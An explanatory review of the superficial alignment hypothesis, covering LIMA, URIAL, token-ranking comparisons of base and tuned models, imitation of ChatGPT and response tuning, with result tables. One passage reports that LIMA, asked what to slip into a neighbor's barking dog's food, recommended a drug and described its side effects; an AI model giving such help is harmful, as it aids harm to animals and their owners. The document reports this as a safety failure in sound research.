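# The superficial alignment hypothesis and latent capabilities in pretrained models

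## What does the superficial alignment hypothesis claim?

The superficial alignment hypothesis claims that a large language model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and skill in the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and that later training mostly sets the style and format of its answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA*, after they had turned a text predictor into a competent assistant with 1,000 examples. Researchers have disputed it ever since, with some of the dispute over evidence and much of it over what the claim means.

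### The stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes, the model assigns probabilities to text and produces a passage by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens before it. In pretraining, developers train the model only on next-token prediction, using an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model is called a base model.

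A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question without answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more story assignments, including one about a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. This is a sensible prediction, since writing assignments on web pages often appear alongside others. Asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and picked none of them. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the programming question about half the time.

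The intuition behind the hypothesis comes from cases where a model shows an ability only half the time, on some samples and not on others. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example where the knowledge is easier to see. He prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

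Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining and after mid-training, a late phase of next-token training on selected text rich in mathematics, code, questions and instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts paired with the answers they want, which teaches it to respond in a question-and-answer format. This is usually called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones people prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can verify, such as a correct number or code that passes its tests, and improves performance in fields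 where such checks exist.

The point where pretraining ends is partly a matter of convention. Lambert lists mid-training among the tools for getting more out of a finished base model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use the checkpoint at the end of the first training stage as their pretrained model. The choice affects any test of the hypothesis, because a model already trained on many worked problems in mid-training will seem to need very little training afterwards.

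### From "unlocking" to a hypothesis

"Alignment" here means adapting a model to its use, whereas in AI safety it usually concerns whether a system pursues the goals its makers intend. Ouyang and colleagues called next-token prediction misaligned because predicting a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They specified that they had aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prefer to call models "adapted" to a task and keep the hypothesis's old name only for historical reasons.

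Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT from GPT-3 by supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. In OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the model, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike suggested the idea behind the hypothesis before it had its name. They proposed thinking of the process as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. They reasoned that the process could teach the model little compared with pretraining, because it used less than 2% of pretraining's compute and data.

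The compute figures support the percentage. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second) and RLHF took 60. Together that is about 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The small amount of compute is weak evidence by itself, though, because it doesn't show what the model learned during fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues also observed something that supports "unlocking" more directly. Code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of their fine-tuning data, yet InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and GPT-3 could do the same tasks with careful prompting. They did not measure this systematically.

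The budget argument is also weaker than it was. Lambert estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. He expects post-training's use of compute to keep growing.

### The claim and its parts

Zhou and colleagues turned the remark into a hypothesis. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". This definition combines several claims, and some could be false even if others are true.

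The superficial alignment hypothesis can be divided into claims about knowledge, capabilities and format. The knowledge claim is that a tuned model has hardly any facts at its disposal that the base model lacked. The capabilities claim is that skills such as solving an equation or writing a working program also come largely from pretraining. This could be false even if the knowledge claim is true, because a model might take all its facts from pretraining and still learn afterwards how to chain them into an argument. The format claim is that post-training steers the model towards replying as a helpful assistant would. The base model has already learned to continue text of this kind, along with exam papers, forum quarrels, encyclopedia entries and much else.

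Zhou and colleagues inferred that if the hypothesis is right, and alignment is largely a matter of learning style, then a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model "sufficiently". A good result from few examples fits the hypothesis but does not establish it, because the same result would appear if the test mainly rewarded style. They also don't specify what level of performance counts as sufficient, which could mean an assistant that people like to talk to or one that solves competition mathematics.

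### Three kinds of evidence

Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort the support for the hypothesis by what stays small.

- Few examples. Zhou and colleagues' training set came to roughly 750,000 tokens, against the terabytes of text that go into pretraining a modern model.
- Few changed parameters. Developers often leave a model's own weights frozen and train a small add-on, less than 1% of the model's size, with good results.
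- No changed parameters. Sometimes a carefully written prompt, or a change in the code that runs the model, gets a base model to follow instructions with every weight left as it was.

In the most extreme example of training few parameters, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, by reinforcement learning. They report that this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 76% to 91%. However, a results table in the same paper lists the model's accuracy before this training as 88.2%, which would shrink the gain to a few points. The model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not start from a base model.

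All of this evidence relies on the inference that if a small intervention is enough to produce an ability, the model must already have had it. The inference is plausible, but "small" means something different in each case. Morris and colleagues' change to the model took up only 26 bytes, but finding it required training in which the model attempted thousands of problems, several times each, and received a reward for every correct answer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to measure the different kinds of smallness on one scale, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model's weights.

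### Two undefined words

They needed a common scale because, they complain, nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of word problem in one attempt out of fifty, and training raises that to forty-five. If one success in fifty counts as having the capability, the training made a latent skill dependable; otherwise, it taught the model a new skill. The two sides can therefore agree on the results and still disagree about what the training did.

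Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, restate the hypothesis as a set of their own claims before testing it. They write that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, where Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and that a small number of examples can "saturate" performance on a task, where Zhou and colleagues wrote that the examples tune a model "sufficiently". The abstract of *Revisiting* keeps the softer "almost all". The stronger wording is much easier to refute, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond that reaching high performance is different from reaching maximum performance.

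The name "superficial alignment hypothesis" can refer to different claims, even within one essay. In his 2025 Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours already in the base model. He calls the superficial alignment hypothesis another name for this theory, then a few paragraphs later calls the hypothesis wrong. He rejects the idea that post-training is cosmetic and that a thousand examples are enough, but accepts that the model's potential comes from pretraining. By the September 2026 edition of his textbook, he had narrowed this view and expected the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter post-training, not for the compute-intensive training of frontier models.

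Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and further training. Training that makes behaviours inside the set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives some probability above zero to a great many strings of tokens, so almost every skill would otherwise count as latent. Whether a skill counts as latent therefore depends on the budget. If a model solves a word problem once in fifty tries, the solution is within reach for someone who can draw fifty samples and check them, but effectively out of reach for someone who takes the first answer. Li and Liu admit that no unique method exists for estimating the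 set.

### What each reading predicts

The strongest reading makes pretraining a ceiling. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this view: reinforcement learning, distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) and prompting can bring out only what pretraining put in. A formula that Li and Liu discuss gives the idea some support. When reinforcement learning has to stay close to the base model, the best it can do is to reweight that model's answers,

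new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. A rare answer with a high reward can become common this way, but an answer with practically no probability at the start stays out. If the ceiling is real, reinforcement learning should never solve a problem that the base model fails however many attempts it gets, and fine-tuning on facts missing from pretraining should not leave the model able to use them. Crude methods of making a model think for longer should also raise its scores with no training at all. One clean counterexample would be enough to break the ceiling, and Li and Liu point to a likely place to look: example answers from a stronger source can carry behaviours that the model would not have produced by itself.

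Raghavendra and colleagues instead test whether performance saturates. They take the hypothesis to predict that scores will rise steeply over the first fine-tuning examples and then flatten, both on math and coding tests with right answers and in human preference comparisons. Steady gains from thousands more examples would count against this version of the hypothesis, even if every gain drew on capabilities already latent in the base model.

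Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend a milder version, in which adding a small amount of information to a pretrained model is enough to reach high performance on many hard tasks of practical interest. This version predicts large early gains and allows slow improvement to continue long after. It is the easiest version to defend, partly because they don't specify how small the addition must be or how high the performance, arguing that no principled threshold exists.

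The claim about format can be tested without any training. If post-training mainly selects a style of answering, a well-prompted base model should come close to its post-trained version, and any remaining differences should be in tone and layout. A prompted base model that is still much worse at reasoning or coding would count against the claim, though a defender could reply that the prompt was poor.

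A higher score after post-training isn't enough to show that post-training creates abilities, because scores can rise under all these readings. Li and Liu require a behaviour that the trained model can reach but the base model could not reach within a stated budget of attempts, prompts and search.

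## How far did a thousand examples take a base model?

The founding experiment for the hypothesis is LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), which Zhou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts paired with answers, without reinforcement learning.

### Choosing the examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts with answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, half from science and technology sites and half from sites on subjects such as cooking and travel. Another 200 came from wikiHow, which publishes how-to articles, and 150 from a Reddit forum where users write stories from a given premise. They took 50 from a research collection of language tasks such as summarizing and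 paraphrasing, and wrote the last 200 themselves. The wikiHow articles average about 1,800 tokens, so they make up nearly half of the 750,000 total.

A lot of human judgment went into the 1,000 examples, some of it from forum users. From Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues kept top answers with a score of at least 10 from users' votes. They discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, and those that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. In the wikiHow articles, they changed the opening "This article" to "The following answer". They began many of the answers they wrote themselves by acknowledging the question, which they suspected helps the model reason in steps. They concede that the effort is significant and hard to scale up.

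Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, which comes to about 470 updates at 32 examples per update. To decide when to stop training, developers often watch perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not trained on, because a rise usually means the model has begun to memorize its training examples. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 unseen Stack Exchange examples rose during training, but so did the grades ChatGPT gave its answers. The researchers therefore picked the final version by hand, from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

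### Wins, ties and losses

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues collected 300 new prompts, 230 written by members of the team and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to a rival's and chose the better one, or marked that neither was significantly better. Four rivals were commercial models as they stood in April 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and DaVinci003, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The team made the fifth, Alpaca 65B, by fine-tuning the same LLaMA 65B on 52,000 examples. The team then repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the results as percentages of the prompts.

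| Rival | People: LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses | GPT-4 as judge: LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 19 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 14 | 23 | 63 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 27 | 26 | 47 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 54 | 23 | 23 |
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 64 | 19 | 17 |

The best-known figures from the experiment combine LIMA's wins and ties. LIMA's answers were as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. Counting only outright wins, the figures are 18%, 33% and 44%, and people preferred GPT-4's answer about three times as often as LIMA's. Some readers missed the difference, as in The Decoder's headline *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level*, which claims more than the table supports.

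The comparison between LIMA and Alpaca is the most useful one for the hypothesis because the two models share a base and differ only in their tuning. LIMA, tuned on 1,000 chosen examples, beat Alpaca, tuned on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The commercial rivals had different base models, so those comparisons mix the strength of the base with the effect of post-training. Zhou and colleagues find it striking that LIMA beat DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF, but LIMA may have won because its base model, LLaMA 65B, was stronger. A cleaner test would have compared two versions of the same base model, one tuned on 1,000 examples and the other given full post-training.

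These results are all from 2023 models, and every rival model in the table is long out of date. The hypothesis still has support, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues reported in 2026 that very small additions still produce large gains in newer base models.

### Quality and safety in absolute terms

Some of the rival models were products that might have been trained on millions of real user prompts, so Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to other models' answers. They rated 50% excellent, 38% acceptable and 12% failures, which means 44 of the 50 met the prompt's requirements. However, 43 of the 50 prompts had a training example in a related format. The team added 13 more unfamiliar prompts to the other seven, and rated 45% of these 20 answers excellent, 35% acceptable and 20% failures. Tuning had carried over to requests that the training set did not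 cover, such as a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin, though 20 answers is a small sample.

Safety was a harder test. Only 13 training examples contained harmful or toxic requests, each answered with a partial or full refusal and an explanation. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the prompt only implied the harm. When a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug and described its side effects. A base model trained on plenty of text about both refusals and dog sedatives could plausibly give either answer, and 13 examples did not make it refuse reliably.

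### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller model, LLaMA 7B, on different datasets. They used 2,000 examples in each run because training this model on 1,000 was less stable. ChatGPT then graded the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 6.

The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored highest, at 3.83. Without the filters for quality and style, the score fell to 3.33. Training on wikiHow examples, which had good answers but only "how to" questions as prompts, gave 3.49. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap between wikiHow and filtered Stack Exchange to the lack of diversity in wikiHow's prompts, but acknowledge that the two websites may differ in other ways. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 examples to 32,000 made no visible difference to the score.

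The hypothesis predicts this flat curve, but the grading scale makes the curve weaker evidence for it. None of the six grade descriptions mentions whether an answer is correct. The top grade is for a clear, complete and insightful answer that is easy to read, for example by "explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". A model could learn such a layout from 2,000 examples and then score no higher after 30,000 more, even if it was learning other things from them.

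Careful curation may also matter less than Zhou and colleagues thought. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on just the 1,000 longest answers from the Alpaca set and compared it with the same model tuned on LIMA's data. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on long answers in 46.3% of cases and the LIMA-trained one in 28.3%. Model judges tend to favor longer answers, but the two models wrote answers of similar length, so length alone does not explain the result. Human judges agreed with GPT-4 in a related comparison. Told to ignore length, they preferred the model trained on the 1,000 long answers to one trained on all 52,000 in 71% of 425 judgments. These results strengthen the case that a small set is enough to produce a pleasing assistant, and they make it seem less likely that LIMA's examples taught the model anything special.

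### Thirty conversations

The dialogue test comes closest to showing a latent skill. Each of LIMA's training examples had only one prompt and one answer, but Zhou and colleagues held 10 live conversations with it and graded each reply. LIMA referred back to earlier messages, and 45.2% of its replies were excellent. But 35.7% were failures, and in 6 of the 10 conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. The team then wrote 10 conversations, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and tuned the base model again from the start on all 1,030 examples. In new conversations that began from the same prompts, excellent replies rose to 76.1% and failures fell to 2.2%, or one reply in 46.

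Early versions of LIMA often ignored instructions about the structure of an answer. When asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five named parts, one early version wrote a plan for an invented café in Pittsburgh under its own headings. In a second, similar test, the team added six training examples with formatting requirements, none of them a marketing plan. LIMA then filled in the parts in order for the same request.

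Zhou and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already supplied the ability to converse and that the extra examples "invoked" it. Their stronger reason is that LIMA could converse, if unreliably, before it had trained on a single conversation. Ordinary sampling could already produce excellent replies, so the later improvement counts as elicitation by Li and Liu's definition. They also argue that 30 examples are too few to teach a skill, but here they assume what the experiment would need to show. Adding the same 30 conversations when fine-tuning a much weaker base model would have tested this assumption by showing how much the gain depends on pretraining.

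The percentages also come from small samples, 19 excellent replies out of 42 before and 35 out of 46 after. Because the conversations were live, the human's messages could differ between the two models. Both versions had already been tuned, and none of the team's comparisons includes the untuned LLaMA 65B, so they show how a lightly tuned model performs but not what the tuning changed. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) makes this criticism of LIMA and similar studies, which it counts as only indirect support for the hypothesis.

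Holding a conversation is also close to a matter of format. The model has to keep track of what came earlier and stay in the role of an assistant. Learning to continue long documents has already given it much practice at keeping track of earlier text. The result gives little reason to expect that 30 examples would improve a model's mathematics or programming as much.

### What the ratings leave out

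The sharpest early criticism was *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The critic first objects that human preferences over 300 prompts are a poor proxy for what users want from a chatbot, such as passing a medical exam or writing code that meets a specification. Zhou and colleagues ran none of the standard benchmarks, which the critic confirmed by checking their whole bibliography. The critic also re-estimated the results without ties, assuming that raters' preferences follow a bell curve and that ties fill a band in the middle. On this estimate, LIMA would win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4, 34% with Claude and 45% with Bard.

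Some replies defended the experiment. One commenter thought human evaluation was generally better than benchmarks, because models may have seen the test questions in training and many benchmarks are badly designed. The same commenter pointed out that GPT-4 was a very hard standard, since it was then the best model anyone could use. Another objected to the critic's benchmarks. Two of them, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects) and HellaSwag (a test of everyday inference), measure capability, and this commenter did not expect alignment training to improve scores on either.

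The second commenter is probably right that MMLU would not have shown how good an assistant LIMA was. But the benchmark would have been a good test of the hypothesis, because the knowledge claim predicts flat MMLU scores. If a heavily post-trained model had scored well above both LIMA and their shared base, that would have seriously weakened the claim. Similar scores for all three would have supported it in a way that preference ratings can't.

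*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports benchmark results of this kind for Mistral 7B, a smaller and newer base model than LIMA's. It compares the base model, a version tuned the way LIMA was, and the instruction-following version made by the company Mistral.

| Measure | Base | LIMA-style tuning | Mistral's own tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math problems solved | 22.4% | 1.4% | 44.0% |
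| Harmful responses to dangerous requests | 92% | 68% | 6% |
| Answers both true and informative | 33% | 28% | 75% |

LIMA-style tuning closed little of the gap on safety and none on the other two measures. The math score fell, but a model that solved 22% of the problems before tuning probably did not lose the ability altogether, so tuning can hide skills as well as bring them out. The results are evidence against the corollary that a thousand examples tune a model "sufficiently", at least for a model of this size.

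One group from the team wrote training prompts, and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Zhou and colleagues disclose in a footnote that the two groups were in significant contact beforehand and came to share assumptions about what a prompt should look like. This would favor LIMA over rivals trained on other people's questions, although its similar grades on unfamiliar prompts suggest that the effect was not large.

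The critic had a related worry about safety, because the team had written most of the sensitive prompts themselves and people are bad at finding the weaknesses in their own designs. The team also did not put the same 30 prompts to GPT-4, Claude or Bard, so nobody can tell whether 80% is a good score. The critic thinks safety matters more than the preference results, because RLHF is meant to make harmful or false answers rare, and a model can win most comparisons while occasionally producing something terrible. Zhou and colleagues accept part of this, writing that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often lead to a weak answer.

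The critic then argued that a few examples can never rule out harmful answers, so the hypothesis is probably false. A commenter replied that the hypothesis does not claim to rule anything out. The critic answered that, because "sufficiently" was undefined, Zhou and colleagues might be content with a model that is safe 80% of the time. By then the two were arguing about the standard rather than the experiment.

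### Imitating ChatGPT

In the same month as LIMA, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed how much a model's ratings can differ from its ability. They studied fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, a cheap way to try to catch up with the leading companies. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

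About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Like LIMA's 65% against DaVinci003, this figure includes ties. Gudibande and colleagues were surprised by how good the models seemed. But on every benchmark they ran of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitation models scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not.

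The explanation was that the model had learned ChatGPT's style. Before tuning, the base model produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After 150 million tokens of imitation, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% rate at which two ChatGPT answers to the same question match in this respect. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a reinforcement learning technique with the same overview, bullet points and closing summary as ChatGPT, but its account was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time can easily miss such errors. GPT-4 showed the same tendency as a judge, which somewhat weakens Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with their human raters. Raghavendra and colleagues later found a similar pattern on math problems. A judge model preferred a LIMA-trained model's answers 84%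 of the time, although a model trained on math examples got three times as many right.

LIMA's ratings therefore cannot show that it had the abilities of the models it was compared with. The imitation study is still good evidence for part of the hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities, and that fine-tuning mostly trains the model to extract knowledge it already has. They caution that ChatGPT may have seen the benchmark questions in training, and that they tried only simple data collection methods and no reinforcement learning.

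One of their results is harder to interpret. They trained models on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, written to resemble Natural Questions, a benchmark of facts found in Wikipedia. This raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark from 20 to 27, whereas training on the broad mix of conversations had lowered it to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The score alone doesn't show whether the model picked up new facts from the 6,000 answers or learned to give the short, direct replies that the benchmark rewards, and so to use facts it already had.

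## Can a base model act as an assistant without being tuned?

LIMA's ratings did not show what tuning changes in a model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models token by token, then tried to get the same behaviour from the base models with a prompt alone.

### Counting the tokens that change

Lin and colleagues gave a tuned model a question and recorded its answer under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. For each token in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the preceding part of the answer, then checked where that token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower, because the base model would then be unlikely to produce it.

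"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF, on 1,000 prompts. The two models ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions in the chat model's responses. The chat model's top token was the base model's second or third choice at another 14.5% of positions, and ranked lower than third at the remaining 7.8%. Two other pairs, in which the tuned model had only supervised fine-tuning, had similarly low shares of tokens ranked below third.

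The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. Some open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello"), some start a list ("Here", "1"), and some introduce a caution or a refusal ("However", "sorry"). "Remember" often introduces a closing reminder. In one answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length were all unshifted. The base model could write the same answer if its text began with "Thank you for asking! The".

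The differences also shrank as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and near the end of the answer the base model gave it a probability close to 1.

This is good evidence for the format claim, but the method makes the two models look more alike than they are. At every position the base model receives the tuned model's preceding words, so by the middle of an answer the approach is already settled and the base model only has to continue it. The count also weights every token equally. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which moves to change could still be very complicated.

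### A prompt in place of tuning

If tuning mostly supplies openings and layout, a prompt should be able to supply them too. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), puts the same 1,011 tokens before every question. These describe a helpful, honest and polite assistant, then give three example questions with answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly restatement of the question, numbered points where they fit and a short summary. The answer about the friend offers comfort and constructive suggestions and explains what is wrong with the request.

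The test of URIAL used 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety. Both used a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
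| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models scored higher with the prompt than their tuned versions did. GPT-4's best score was 4.80. Most of the 1,000 questions had nothing to do with renewable energy or detectives, the topics in the prompt, so the content of the good answers must have come from pretraining.

The style of the examples mattered a great deal. Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 with plainly written examples and 3.72 with examples retrieved for their similarity to the question. Its factuality score rose from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL, although URIAL's prompt contained no facts about most of the questions. The fuller layout may have led the model to recall more facts, or GPT-4 may have rated better-looking answers as more accurate. Human annotators agreed with the GPT-based judgments in 87.8% of pairwise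 comparisons, but Gudibande and colleagues had found that people also overrate the accuracy of better-looking answers.

Lin and colleagues do not propose URIAL as a general replacement for tuning. They found that the open models they tested were weak at coding and mathematics, with or without URIAL, and think such tasks may still need tuning. They also found that tuning can make a model's answers worse. Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, but the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that it had not.

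A prompted base model could match a tuned model's average scores while covering less in its answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared answers to open-ended questions, many of them controversial. They found that a single answer from Llama 2 Chat often covered points that the base model made only across several samples, and that the material missing from the tuned answers was mostly unhelpful. When they prompted Llama 2 and Mistral base models with examples and hints about the desired content, the answers were as similar to the tuned model's answers as those were to each other.

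Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, the model has that capacity. This fits Li and Liu's definition of elicitation. But the hints carry some information about what to say, so the experiment shows that the base model can write such an answer but doesn't show whether it would choose the same points unaided.

### Where the prompt falls short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL more widely. They compared nine base models using URIAL with their makers' tuned versions on MT-Bench. In this benchmark, GPT-4 grades a model's first answer and its answer to a follow-up, each out of 10. The tuned version had the higher average in all nine cases.

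| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned models on first answers only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned models improved by about a point and a half on each answer, while the base models with URIAL barely improved on the first answer and got worse on the second. Post-training may have contributed more to the newer models, or URIAL's prompt may suit them less well, but this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

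Some of URIAL's success came from its text-generation settings. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated words. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 already scored 6.61 on first answers, against 7.00 with URIAL. Tuning made this existing ability more dependable. The base model's scores varied widely with the settings, while the tuned version did about equally well under all of them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the model's probabilities so that even fairly random sampling gives good text.

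Base models prompted with URIAL are weaker on follow-ups partly because all of URIAL's examples stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues wrote two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, closing more than half of the gap to the tuned model. Adding more single-turn examples improved first answers up to about 30 examples and then stopped helping, but it made follow-ups worse, probably because the model kept answering in the style of the examples.

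They also searched 100 candidates for the extra examples that raised the MT-Bench score most. Adding three of these raised the score for Llama-3.1-8B's first answers to 7.81, close to the tuned version's 8.27. However, the search had chosen the examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself. On AlpacaEval, a different set of 805 prompts, they raised the win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

The comparison with fine-tuning on the same examples is more favourable to the hypothesis. For Mistral 7B v0.2, up to about 50 examples gave nearly the same first-answer score whether they were used in the prompt or for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning scored higher with more data, and it improved answers to follow-up questions even though its examples had only one turn. A small amount of tuning thus seems to have much the same effect as a prompt, while a larger amount has an effect that prompts did not reproduce.

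### Answers without questions

URIAL still shows the base model questions paired with good answers. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on LIMA's answers, replacing each question with an empty string. They call this response tuning, and its training data could not teach the models how an answer relates to a question.

The baseline for each result was the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. The comparison used AlpacaEval, in which a model judges which answer is better, with an adjustment for length. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. The other methods tested were fine-tuning on a single narrow task and a method with no training at all.

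| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B wins (%) | OLMo-7B wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA answers without questions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Math word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4 | not tested |

Response tuning came close to instruction tuning, so the models must have learned to connect questions with answers in pretraining. Some answers begin by repeating the question, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that just under 10% of LIMA's answers do so, and OLMo's win rate was almost the same after they removed the repetition.

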